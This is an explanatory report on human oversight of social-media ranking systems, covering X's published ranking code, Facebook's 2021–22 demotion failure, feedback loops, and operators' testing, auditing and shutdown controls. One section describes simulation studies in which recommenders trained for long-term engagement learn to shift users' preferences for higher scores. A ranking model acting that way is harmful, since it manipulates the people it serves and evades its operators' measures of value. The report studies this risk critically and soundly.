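# Human oversight, control and shutdown of large automated content-ranking systems

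## How does a large content-ranking system decide what people see?

A content-ranking system is the software that a social network or video platform uses to select, score, filter and order posts for each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all run one, and it produces the feed that people see when they open the app. The operator is the company that runs the system, including its engineers and managers. Its employees choose goals, write rules and set numerical values, but they don't pick the individual posts that each person sees. The software does that by applying their choices at a scale no editorial staff could match. Human control over a feed therefore depends on how well people can understand, change and stop the software.

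The first social networks used a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. According to *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, an explainer from the American research institute Brookings, operators moved on because the volume of posts grew while users' free time did not, and because accounts that posted constantly crowded out the others. Engineers could instead write ranking rules by hand, such as one that puts a user's favourite friend first, but these rules rely on the engineers' guesses about what people like, and each new rule makes the code harder to maintain. Every major platform now relies on machine learning, in which a model uses records of past behaviour to predict what a user will react to.

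X, formerly Twitter, is the most useful example because it has published much of the code behind its default For You feed. It first released code in March 2023, followed by a large update in September 2025 and a rewritten version in January 2026. The releases are incomplete and details differ between versions, so the dates below matter.

### Retrieving candidates

X builds its For You feed in four stages: retrieval, scoring, filtering and assembly. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, traced these stages through the 2025 code by following a single post. The post is a reply by an author who pays for X's blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow.

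For each request, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for the user's feed, because scoring everything on the platform would take too long and cost too much. According to the description that X published with the 2025 code, about half of the candidates come from accounts the user follows. A component that merges about 35 sources supplies the rest, including the reply, from accounts the user doesn't follow.

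The 2026 version uses two learned models to find posts by strangers, according to the notes to its code (X, 2026). One model turns a user's characteristics and past activity into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. The software then retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. This comparison is fast but rough, and it has large consequences because posts that aren't retrieved are never scored.

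Some filters run before any scoring. In the 2025 code, a reply must be less than 48 hours old, not duplicate another candidate and be new to the viewer. The 2026 version also drops posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted and posts containing muted words. The software then attaches information to each remaining candidate, such as the author's checkmark status and a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests.

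### The score

Next comes the ranking model, the learned model that predicts how a user will react to each candidate. In the 2025 code it produced 15 probabilities per post: the chance that this viewer will like it, reply to it, and so on. A short formula turns them into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The score weights are numbers that set how much each predicted action counts. Twitter's weights of 2023 show how much depends on them. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, drew attention to a file in that year's release that listed them. Bekavac and Mayer give them as ratios to a like: 27 for a reply, and 150 for a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author. These figures are history, but the arithmetic has not changed. Take two invented posts competing for one viewer's attention:

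| Predicted action | Weight (2023, like = 1) | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.002 | 0.054 | 0.01 | 0.270 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 150 | 0.0005 | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.300 |
| **Score** | | | **0.229** | | **0.600** |

Post B ranks first by a wide margin, although the viewer is more than three times as likely to like post A. Half of B's score comes from an event with a predicted probability of 1 in 500 per viewing. The formula does not account for whether the replies are friendly or angry.

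X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and they are quite different. The Russian-language news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. On likes and replies alone, post A now scores 0.060 and post B 0.065. B still ranks higher, but only just, because someone changed the weights while the predictions stayed the same.

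Negative reactions carry far larger weights, at −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of reports already made. Readers of the code soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a huge weight they would barely affect the ranking. With this weight, even a small predicted chance of a report can change the order of posts. If the model gave post B a 1 in 40,000 chance of a report from this viewer, and post A none, B would lose about 0.006 points and fall behind A.

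The system then multiplies the summed score by further factors. Under the code's default settings, the score of the reply that Bekavac and Mayer followed was multiplied by 0.75 because it came from an account the viewer does not follow, and by 0.75 again because it was a reply, which left 0.5625 of the original score. The August 2026 version keeps the 0.75 factor for unfollowed accounts. Applied only to post B, this factor would reduce its score from 0.065 to 0.049 and rank post A first.

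Other adjustments serve variety. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, describes how successive posts by one author keep 100%, 62.5%, 43.75% and then about 34% of their scores, but never less than 25%. The same version can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. The order of posts thus depends on both predictions and editorial preferences, which X's staff have written down as multipliers.

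### Filtering and demotion

A post with a high score may still not be shown, because operators also run moderation classifiers, which are models trained to recognise spam, gore, adult material or other content that breaks or comes close to breaking a platform's rules. A classifier labels a post, and separate rules determine what happens to posts with that label. In the 2025 code, four filters could remove posts that Grok, X's large language model, had labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filters were off by default, and it is unclear from the release whether X had switched them on.

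Operators can also demote a post instead of removing it, which means lowering its score so that fewer people see it. They often do this to "borderline" posts, which do not clearly break a rule but which the operator does not want to spread. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that platforms increasingly demote posts without notifying their authors, who can only guess why they have fewer readers.

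In the August 2026 version, the visibility rules allow a post, place it behind a warning or drop it from the feed. They are stricter when the viewer does not follow the author, and JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only in that case. One of them relies on a spam classifier that X has tuned to miss as little spam as possible, which means it also flags more legitimate posts. A post labeled as spam can disappear from non-followers' feeds while followers still see and react to it. To the author this feels much like demotion, although the post is removed from some feeds rather than given a lower score.

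X has begun a pilot that lets a random selection of accounts download the labels applied to them and their posts over the previous month, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X has kept the Grok systems that predict rule violations private, on the grounds that spammers would exploit them.

### Assembling the feed

The last stage combines the remaining posts with the other content X shows. In 2025, the code inserted about twenty other modules at fixed positions, including advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. According to JOPR's reading, the August 2026 version selects 50 posts and shows 35. The extra 15 replace posts that the visibility rules remove after ranking.

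Advertising also affects the order of ordinary posts. The software separates ranked posts that are safe to show beside an advertisement from those that are not, and may rearrange the feed so that advertisements appear beside the safe ones. X stores scored candidate posts for 180 seconds to save computing, so a user who refreshes within that time may get a feed built from the same candidates.

### How reactions become training data

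The operator records how users respond to what they see and uses these records to train or steer the ranking. Each recorded action, such as a like, a reply, a mute or ten seconds spent looking at a video, is called an engagement signal. X's software collects these signals in a continuous stream.

Some user actions affect ranking almost at once. The user's recent activity is an input to the ranking model, and in the 2026 version it is the main one, since X claims to have removed every hand-designed relevance signal. Reactions to a post also affect its ranking. Messing, writing about the 2023 system, explained that early reactions come to dominate the predictions for a post, so its first few minutes strongly influence how many people see it.

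The slower effect comes through retraining. A ranking model gets worse as tastes and topics change, so operators retrain it on newer records. These are largely reactions to posts the previous model showed people, since people can't react to posts they never saw. If post B had gone to the top of a million feeds, the next round of training data would include many replies to posts like B and little about how people would have reacted to A.

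This loop makes it hard to tell from the code what effect any single setting has. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the resulting gain in audience could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the post, although many people had assumed it would match the multiplier. He added that only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had run the experiment.

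### Testing and reversing changes

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. X's code is built to run such tests. Many of its settings get their values while the system runs, and those values can differ between experimental groups, so two people who open the app at the same moment may have their feeds ranked differently.

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom the operator keeps off a feature or change for a long time, to measure its cumulative effect. A two-week A/B test might show that people reply more under new weights, and a holdout can show whether they still use the service a year later. The August 2026 code contains a similar mechanism that withholds a fixed share of pairings between posts and viewers, though the share is zero by default.

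When a change goes wrong, engineers can attempt a rollback, which returns a running system to an earlier version of its code, settings or model. The reactions that users gave in the meantime stay in the training data unless somebody removes them. If the operator has to turn off the ranking model itself, it needs a fallback ranking, a simpler ordering such as newest or most popular. Without one, the app would have no order in which to show the candidates.

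### Oversight, intervention and shutdown

People who call for "human control" of feeds may mean any of three abilities, and having one of them does not bring the others.

Oversight is the ability to understand what the system is doing and why. Engineers can see the most, through code, logs and experiments. Managers mostly depend on what the engineers measure and report. Outside auditors and researchers work from whatever the operator discloses or what they can observe in feeds. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, gives these outsiders more information. It requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking in plain language. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union must also explain the design and logic of their systems to regulators on demand, and give approved researchers access to non-public data needed to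 study risks to society. Users see only their own feed and, at times, a label or a short explanation.

Intervention is the ability to change the system while it is running. Engineers can edit a weight, add a filter or retrain a model. In 2023, Twitter kept its weights apart from the main code because staff adjusted them so often. Managers decide which goals the changes should serve and which changes go live. Users can mute an author or mark a post as uninteresting, which changes their own feed and, through the training data, slightly changes other people's. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Regulators can press an operator to reduce risks from its ranking, but the operator's engineers have to make the change. Auditors can recommend changes, but as Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge of their own work, the power to act stays with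 the audited company.

Shutdown is the ability to stop the entire service, the ranking as a whole (with a fallback in its place), or a single part of the system. A kill switch is a control prepared in advance that turns off a component or feature at once. X's 2025 code, for example, has on/off settings for its Grok labels and for an alternative ranking model. Engineers have the technical means to stop the system, and managers have the authority to order them to do it. A user can avoid the ranking by choosing a chronological feed, but this doesn't change anyone else's feed. A regulator or court may be able to order a stop, but the operator would have to carry it out. An engineer with access to the controls can switch off a ranking model that nobody at the company understands, while a researcher without access can't, even after finding exactly what is wrong with it.

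## Why is it hard even for its engineers to predict what the system will do?

A ranking system's engineers can read its code, look up every score weight and search the logs, but they still struggle to predict how a change will affect people's feeds. Some causes are common to all large software, while others come from machine learning, which makes the system's behaviour depend on data as well as code.

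### Entangled parts

Programmers usually keep large software manageable by dividing it into parts that they can change separately. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues based on their experience at Google, explains why this division breaks down once models learn from data. They called the problem entanglement and summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so how much it relies on one of them depends on all the others. If the values of a single input shift, the model may use every other input differently after retraining. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings or the way engineers sample the training data.

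Even fixing an error in the data can make a ranking model's predictions worse. Suppose a model uses the length of each video, and a logging error has made every recorded length 10% too long. The model learned from the wrong lengths and works well with them. When somebody fixes the error, the predictions get worse because every video now appears shorter than it would have in the training data. The person who made the fix may work on another team and not know that the ranking model uses that field.

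Improving one model can also make the whole system worse. Engineers often combine several models because their mistakes partly cancel out, but improving one can make the combination less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide with those of the others. Engineers also commonly take the shortcut of training a small second model to correct the first. This is quick, but the correction fits the first model's particular errors, so it no longer fits once that model is improved. Sculley and colleagues warned that with several such layers, a team can reach a deadlock in which improving any one component harms the whole system.

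### Features without names

Engineers can reason about an input such as an author's follower count because someone chose and named it. Learned models also create features that have no names. X's 2025 code, for example, includes jobs that sort some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, which the system then uses to find and rank posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found nothing in the release that explains what each community stands for. X's staff can look at a community's members and guess that it is about, say, Brazilian football. At one minute per community, one person would need about 60 working weeks to review them all, and would have to start again whenever X regrouped the accounts.

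The lists of numbers that newer models use to represent users and posts are even harder to interpret. In May 2026, X published a small working version of its model that uses 256 numbers for each user and each post. Machine Learning At Scale, an engineering newsletter, called it a toy and said the real one is almost certainly about ten times larger in every respect. None of the 256 positions is reserved for a topic or a tone. Training sets the numbers to whatever values improve the model's predictions, and training the model again may produce quite different values that work equally well. Engineers can see that two posts have similar numbers, but they have no list that translates the similarity into words.

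The way X stores these numbers also complicates prediction. The software uses hash functions, formulas that turn an identifier into a row number in a table. Two unrelated identifiers can get the same row, which mixes what the model has learned about both. X uses several hash functions at once, so a complete overlap is unlikely.

Labels from a large language model have more readable names, such as "spam" or "low quality", but the criteria the model applies don't appear in the ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer also point out that running Grok again on the same post may produce a different label. X stores the first answer and reuses it, so the feed stays consistent, but an engineer who tries to reproduce the decision may fail.

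### Many teams, one system

The system's size would make it hard to predict even without machine learning. X's 2025 release has roughly 615,000 lines of code spread over dozens of services, and a single update added 65,319 of them. In March 2023 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. No engineer can understand all of a system this large that changes this often. Twenty independent on/off settings allow more than a million combinations, and each team tests its own change against the system as it stands that week, rarely against all the other changes under way.

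Teams also depend on each other without knowing it. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. Suppose an advertising team builds a classifier for political posts and logs the results. A feed team with a deadline finds the log and starts using it to rank posts. When the advertising team later makes its classifier stricter, the feed ranks political posts differently, and neither team has reason to suspect the other.

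Facebook privacy engineers raised a related worry in a 2021 memo, which was leaked and published by Motherboard in April 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Leaked memo*, they warned that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, and so could not confidently promise regulators that it would keep particular data out of particular uses. The memo came from the advertising and business side, as the privacy association IAPP noted, and it concerned personal data rather than feed ranking. Facebook replied that it was "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the document that the company could not comply with privacy law. That reply did not answer the engineers' more basic complaint. If a company can't trace where a piece of data goes, its engineers can't list everything that will change when they alter it.

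Old code also makes the system harder to predict. When X rebuilt its feed in 2025, it left three earlier pipelines in the published repository that the new feed doesn't use. These pipelines refer to 36 settings that no longer exist in the release. Bekavac and Mayer admit that without a check for unused code, they would have reported mechanisms that X had already retired. Old code can also start running again. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

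### A target that stands in for another

A system can also do exactly what its engineers trained it to do and still disappoint them. Operators want people to find the service worthwhile and keep coming back, but they can't measure that for every post, so they train the ranking model on engagement signals as a measurable proxy.

In a 2018 post quoted in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described one way engagement fails as a proxy. Wherever Facebook drew the line for what it allowed, he wrote, people engaged more with posts as they got closer to it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A model that predicts engagement accurately will therefore rank such posts higher, and better predictions make this worse. Facebook added a correction on top of the engagement score to demote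 these posts, and the quality of the feed then depended on that correction working.

### Facebook's failed demotions

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the company's main feed. The ranking system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly found to be spreading misinformation. Instead, it gave those posts extra distribution, and views of the accounts' content rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

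The Verge obtained the internal report and published its story at the end of that month. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. While it was active, the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and the Russian state media that Facebook had promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine. Facebook classed the problem as a level-one "site event", its second most serious category, below level zero for emergencies such as a global outage.

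Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the incident but played down its effects. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had found "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He said Meta had traced the inconsistencies to a software bug and that there had been no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics. The bug had not affected posts that broke the rules badly enough to be deleted. Osborne also argued that very few posts are eligible for demotion but, as Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, he gave no data to support this.

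A 30% rise could still have had a negligible overall effect. If the affected accounts had drawn 1 in every 1,000 views, the rise would have taken them to 1.3 in 1,000, and a company-wide average would hardly have changed. The internal report said the failure exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". That figure seems to count views that the fault could have affected, and it does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. But Meta did not publish the number of posts or extra views, so nobody outside the company can check whether the harm was small.

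The incident is better evidence that faults in these systems are hard to diagnose. Engineers with full access to the system, who knew something was wrong and treated it as urgent, needed about five months to fix it. The fault came and went, which probably made it harder to diagnose, because engineers have little to examine while a fault isn't showing. Meta did not explain in its statement what the bug was or why it stayed dormant for two years, so we can't attribute it to entanglement or learned features.

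### Small differences that grow

Forecasting is difficult even when every part works as designed, because the system learns from reactions to its own earlier choices. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a feed covers two topics, gardening and cycling, and gives each half of its exposure at the start. People click on 10% of the gardening posts they see and 11% of the cycling posts. From then on, the system divides each round's exposure in proportion to the previous round's clicks. The ratio of cycling to gardening exposure grows by a factor of 1.1 every round, so after *n* rounds:

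cycling's share of exposure = 1.1ⁿ / (1 + 1.1ⁿ)

Cycling has 52% of the exposure after one round, 62% after five, 72% after ten and 87% after twenty, even though users still click on 11% of the cycling items and 10% of the items on the other topic.

An engineer who had estimated both click rates at 10.5%, an error of only half a percentage point each, would have forecast a permanent even split. If the engineer had stopped the experiment after the first round, they would have recorded a shift of about two points and probably thought little of it, which is one reason short A/B tests miss slow effects. The shift is also slow to reverse. If gardening posts improved after round twenty and began to draw clicks 12% of the time, they would need about 22 more rounds to get back to half.

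Real feeds are less extreme because operators personalise them and add rules for variety, and new posts arrive all the time. Engineers can also weaken the loop. Sculley and colleagues suggest showing some items at random, or keeping part of the training data free from the model's influence. Methods that deliberately try uncertain options would suit the problem better in theory, but they don't necessarily scale to the number of choices in a large system.

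They worried more about feedback loops between separate systems. One model might choose the products on a web page while another picks the reviews beside them. If engineers improve the product model, people's clicks on the reviews will change, and so will the review model, even though nobody has edited it. On a social network, the feed and the notifications could affect each other in the same way. Engineers who study only one system would not find the loop.

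### Could a system gain by changing its users?

In the gardening example, people's tastes stayed fixed. If what people see can change what they like, a system can improve its predictions either by getting better at predicting the users it has or by making users easier to predict. Making users easier to predict changes the data the system receives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call a change in a system's data caused by its own behaviour an auto-induced distributional shift. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid crashes and so changes the traffic data it receives. In a news feed, it could mean that moderate readers leave and the predictable ones stay, or that a reader's interests narrow.

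A ranking system can learn to make its users more predictable without any engineer intending it. The opportunity exists whenever some users are easier to predict than others, and whether a system exploits it depends on the training method. A model trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded for making later clicks easier to predict, so the incentive stays what Krueger and colleagues call hidden. They were concerned that an apparently harmless change to the training could reveal the incentive, leading the system to act on it.

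In a deliberately simple test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would vary less in the next round and become easier to predict. Standard training almost never produced this strategy. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, with slightly altered settings. When the group was large, the learners often sacrificed accuracy now for easier predictions later, even though the measure of success had not changed.

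The researchers got a similar result in a toy news recommender with 20 learners. The outer loop raised accuracy faster, but it also made the simulated users' interests drift faster and further. But the researchers had built the drift into the simulation, where seeing an article always increased interest in its topic, so the experiment could only show that the outer loop made the drift stronger. Even this held only for learners that were more than 60% accurate. As a remedy, the researchers proposed moving learners between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

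An operator that compares versions of its model over several weeks and keeps the most successful is running a loose equivalent of the outer loop, whether people or AI agents propose the versions. Some operators train directly for long-term engagement through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the most reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this case in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users chose items according to their preferences, which shifted towards what they expected the feed to offer. Users with particular preferences behaved less randomly, which made higher engagement possible.

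The researchers scored each system on engagement, and then again by how well the same items would have suited the users' original preferences, or the preferences that they would have developed with a random feed:

| Simulated system | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
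| Trained for long-term engagement, with the other two scores added to its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement by drawing users towards one narrow set of preferences. Judged by their original preferences, what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. Training for immediate engagement reduced this shift but did not remove it. The system in the last row gave up some engagement and did much better on the other two measures. An operator that looked only at engagement would have chosen the system in the middle row.

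Neither paper shows that this happens outside simulation. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which the long-term system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real settings may not have this property. They wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". They do cite earlier studies in which changes to what people saw affected their mood, beliefs or behaviour. Those studies make the mechanism plausible, but they fall well short of showing that a live ranking system has learned to steer its users because this raises its score. To show that, a platform would have to assign people at random to a long-term or a short-sighted system and track whether their preferences moved in the direction that favours engagement. Nobody has published such a test, so the size of the risk is still unknown.

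### Do fewer parts make a system easier to understand?

X's January 2026 rewrite seems to address much of the complaint about complexity. X claims to have removed the hand-designed relevance signals and "most heuristics", the rules of thumb engineers had written. It replaced them with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which predicts what users will do next from their recent activity.

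Some kinds of prediction do become easier. X reports much simpler data pipelines, and once engineers remove an input, another team's changes to it can no longer affect the ranking unexpectedly. The new model also scores each post independently of the others in its batch, so an engineer can investigate a strange result by scoring that post alone.

The ranking model now makes decisions that engineers once wrote into the code, which makes those decisions harder to inspect. X's treatment of the paid checkmark is an example. In 2023, X's public code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by four for followers and by two for everybody else. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, and the checkmark had become one of many inputs to the ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer could establish that the model received it, but not whether it raised or lowered a post's score. X's engineers could find out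 by scoring the same posts with and without the checkmark, but they would have to think of running that test and repeat it after each retraining. If they disliked the result, they would have to change the training data, remove the input or add a rule to counteract the model, rather than just delete a multiplier.

X still uses many rules around the transformer, including filters, score weights and adjustments for variety. In May 2026 the company added new classifiers, a system for placing advertisements and more kinds of information about each post. The overall pipeline is probably easier to maintain than the old one, but the part that matters most for ranking is harder to explain. X's engineers can state exactly what a weight of −234 does to a score, but they can't look up why the model gives one post a 1 in 40,000 chance of being reported and another almost none.

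## How do operators test and monitor their own ranking systems?

Engineers can't tell from the code how a change will affect people's feeds, so they have to test it. For example, an engineer at a platform like X might want to raise the weight on predicted replies from 5 to 8 to encourage livelier conversations. A large operator would typically put this proposal through offline evaluation, an A/B test, a launch review and a staged release, then monitor the system.

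*Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report commissioned by the British regulator Ofcom, sorts the available methods into observation, experiment and self-report. Operators can count what appears in feeds, change the system for some users and compare them with others, or ask users what they have seen. Experiments give the best evidence that the ranking caused a result. Pattrn's researchers consulted 31 experts but spoke directly with only two social platforms, so their account of internal practice is partly second-hand.

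### Offline evaluation

Offline evaluation means testing a change on recorded data before any user sees it. Engineers can re-rank last week's posts under the new weight and see which posts move up. To test a new ranking model, they hide some of the recorded reactions and check how well the model predicts them. This catches broken code and clearly worse predictions. But if a weight of 8 brings up posts that nobody saw last week, the engineers have no recorded reactions to those posts.

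The offline score is also a stand-in for what the operator wants. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the process at DASHEN, a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. DASHEN's offline score combines measures of clicks and watch time, while its A/B tests measure the share of users who consume content and the total time they spend. A higher offline score therefore doesn't guarantee a better A/B result. *AutoLR* also warns that if a change passes on one lucky run and becomes the new baseline, engineers will judge every later change against a result they may not be able to reproduce.

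Operators can add tests for known dangers. In functional testing, engineers write cases where they already know what the system should or shouldn't recommend, then check its output against them. Facebook has also trained bots to imitate users on a copy of the platform that real people never see. Pattrn's researchers rated such simulations poorly because nobody can guarantee that the bots behave like people.

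### The A/B test and its guardrails

Next, the operator might apply the new weight to 1% of users and compare them with another 1%. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) brings together knowledge about such tests from 26 experts at 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and Meta has reported hundreds of thousands. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, though on social media it may take less than a week.

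A short test is good at finding common effects that appear quickly. Suppose it shows that a new ranking weight increases replies by 4% and reports of abuse by 2%. The operator then needs a rule for weighing one against the other. Many use guardrail metrics, which are measures that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. If reports may rise by at most 1%, the new weight fails, however many replies it brings. DASHEN applies the same kind of veto.

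A large platform monitors dozens or hundreds of metrics, according to Pattrn, and may require a human review when a test pushes one of them past its threshold. If an operator applies the common 5% standard of statistical significance to 100 metrics, about five will appear to move even when the tested change has no effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Thresholds also can't detect harm to anything the operator doesn't measure.

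### Counting harmful views

Harm is much harder to measure than replies, because the harmful posts that matter are the ones that the operator's moderation classifiers missed. The operator has usually already removed or demoted the ones they found. Operators therefore draw a random sample of what people viewed and pay human reviewers to label it. YouTube uses this method to publish a "violative view rate", the estimated percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Meta publishes a similar figure called prevalence.

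To compare harm between the two groups of an A/B test, reviewers have to label views from both. A usual rule gives the number of labelled views needed in each group:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here *p* is the current share of harmful views and *δ* is the rise that the operator wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives the test about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Suppose 0.05% of views are harmful, or 1 in 2,000, and the new reply weight would raise this by a tenth, to 0.055%. Then *p* is 0.0005, *δ* is 0.00005, and *n* comes to about 3.2 million. The other rows below apply the same rule to more common and rarer harms:

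| Harmful views now | After a rise of one tenth | Labelled views needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 30,400 |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 318,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.055% | 3.2 million |
| 0.005% | 0.0055% | 32 million |

At 30 seconds per view, labelling both groups in the third row would take about 53,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 30 reviewers. No operator could do this for each of 10,000 experiments. With a more practical 100,000 labels per group, the test would reliably detect only a rise of more than half, from 0.05% to about 0.08%. On a platform with a billion views a day, an undetected rise of one tenth would mean 50,000 more harmful views a day.

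These figures are also correct only if the views are independent, and they usually aren't. Somebody who has just watched one video promoting self-harm is more likely to be shown another, so the operator learns less from ten views by one person than from one view each by ten people. Operators therefore need to sample more views than these figures suggest. They can reduce the number by sampling more heavily where they expect harm, such as in certain groups, and correcting for this in the estimate. But this only helps when they can guess where the harm is.

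Pattrn notes that the reviewers who label posts often disagree about what a policy means, and that a violative view rate doesn't measure severity. Child sexual abuse material may reach so few users that it hardly affects the rate, even though a single item should cause alarm. Surveys and user reports cost less than labelling, but reports arrive after people have seen the post, and organised groups can file false ones. A change that causes rare but serious harm can therefore pass an A/B test without affecting any metric.

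### Launch review and internal audits

At the launch review, people decide whether to release the change to everyone. At DASHEN, Zhang and colleagues explain, reviewers consider the offline results, the A/B test, the guardrails and whether the software is ready. AI agents now prepare many of the proposals there, but humans still make the decision. One platform told Pattrn about a committee of product, engineering and trust-and-safety staff that can make binding decisions.

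Reviewers can notice problems that metrics don't capture, such as extra replies being mostly insults. Sigerson and colleagues describe test results as one of several inputs, alongside judgements about drawbacks and benefits that the metrics leave out. But reviewers depend on the evidence available to them, and they have an incentive to approve changes that raise engagement because delaying them costs money. A safety fix that lowers engagement also costs money.

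An internal audit is a slower kind of review, which starts by asking what could go wrong and only then chooses what to measure. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a framework with five stages, called SMACTR after their initials:

- **Scoping:** auditors establish what the system is for, which principles it should meet and whom it could harm. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
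- **Mapping:** they identify everyone involved, interview engineers and begin a list of possible failures, a method borrowed from aerospace and other safety engineering.
- **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents that should exist, including descriptions of the data and of each model's intended uses and weaknesses. If documents are missing, they may require the product team to write them.
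- **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, using inputs chosen from the list of failures, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
- **Reflection:** they compare the results with the original principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks with the engineers. They may also recommend abandoning the project.

Auditors testing the new reply weight might suspect that harassment attracts replies. They could build test feeds for users who are already receiving abuse, rather than wait for a handful of such cases to appear in a random sample. Because auditors can choose cases this way, an audit is much better suited to rare harms than an A/B test.

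Raji and colleagues illustrated SMACTR with two invented projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening child abuse cases, so their paper doesn't show how well it works on a ranking system. They describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is hard to combine with running 27 or more experiments a day. An operator could realistically audit only major changes or the system as a whole, and the framework doesn't specify how to choose what to audit. It also relies on engineers cooperating and handing over documents, as Bekavac and Mayer point out. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors have difficulty being independent because they work for the company they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

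### Release, monitoring and incidents

After approval, a cautious operator releases the change in stages. It might start with employees or paid testers, then move to 1% of users, 10%, and finally everyone, stopping if something looks wrong. This catches crashes, overloaded servers and faults that appear only on certain phones or in certain countries. A problem that affects one user in a million may go unnoticed until the last stage.

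Engineers monitor a ranking system by setting alerts for metrics that leave their usual range and watching for sudden increases in user reports. Alerts detect sudden changes well but gradual ones poorly, because the usual range shifts along with the metric. They also don't identify the cause of a problem. When the demotions failed at Facebook, engineers spent months looking for the cause.

Engineers can trace a bad recommendation back through the system by looking up the scores and labels the post received at each stage, then removing parts of the system one at a time to see whether the post would still appear. This works only if the operator has logged what each user saw and why, and such logs raise privacy concerns. In 2021 a Facebook feature asked people who had watched a video of police violence against a Black man whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about primates". Facebook turned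 off the feature and related ones, then looked for the source of the label.

An incident report should record the cause, the effects and the repair so that other teams can avoid the same fault, but outsiders rarely see one. Pattrn found few public case studies in 2023, because platform failures mostly stay private unless they attract wide publicity.

### Three blind spots of A/B tests

An operator could follow all these steps carefully and still get a wrong answer from its A/B test, even about common effects.

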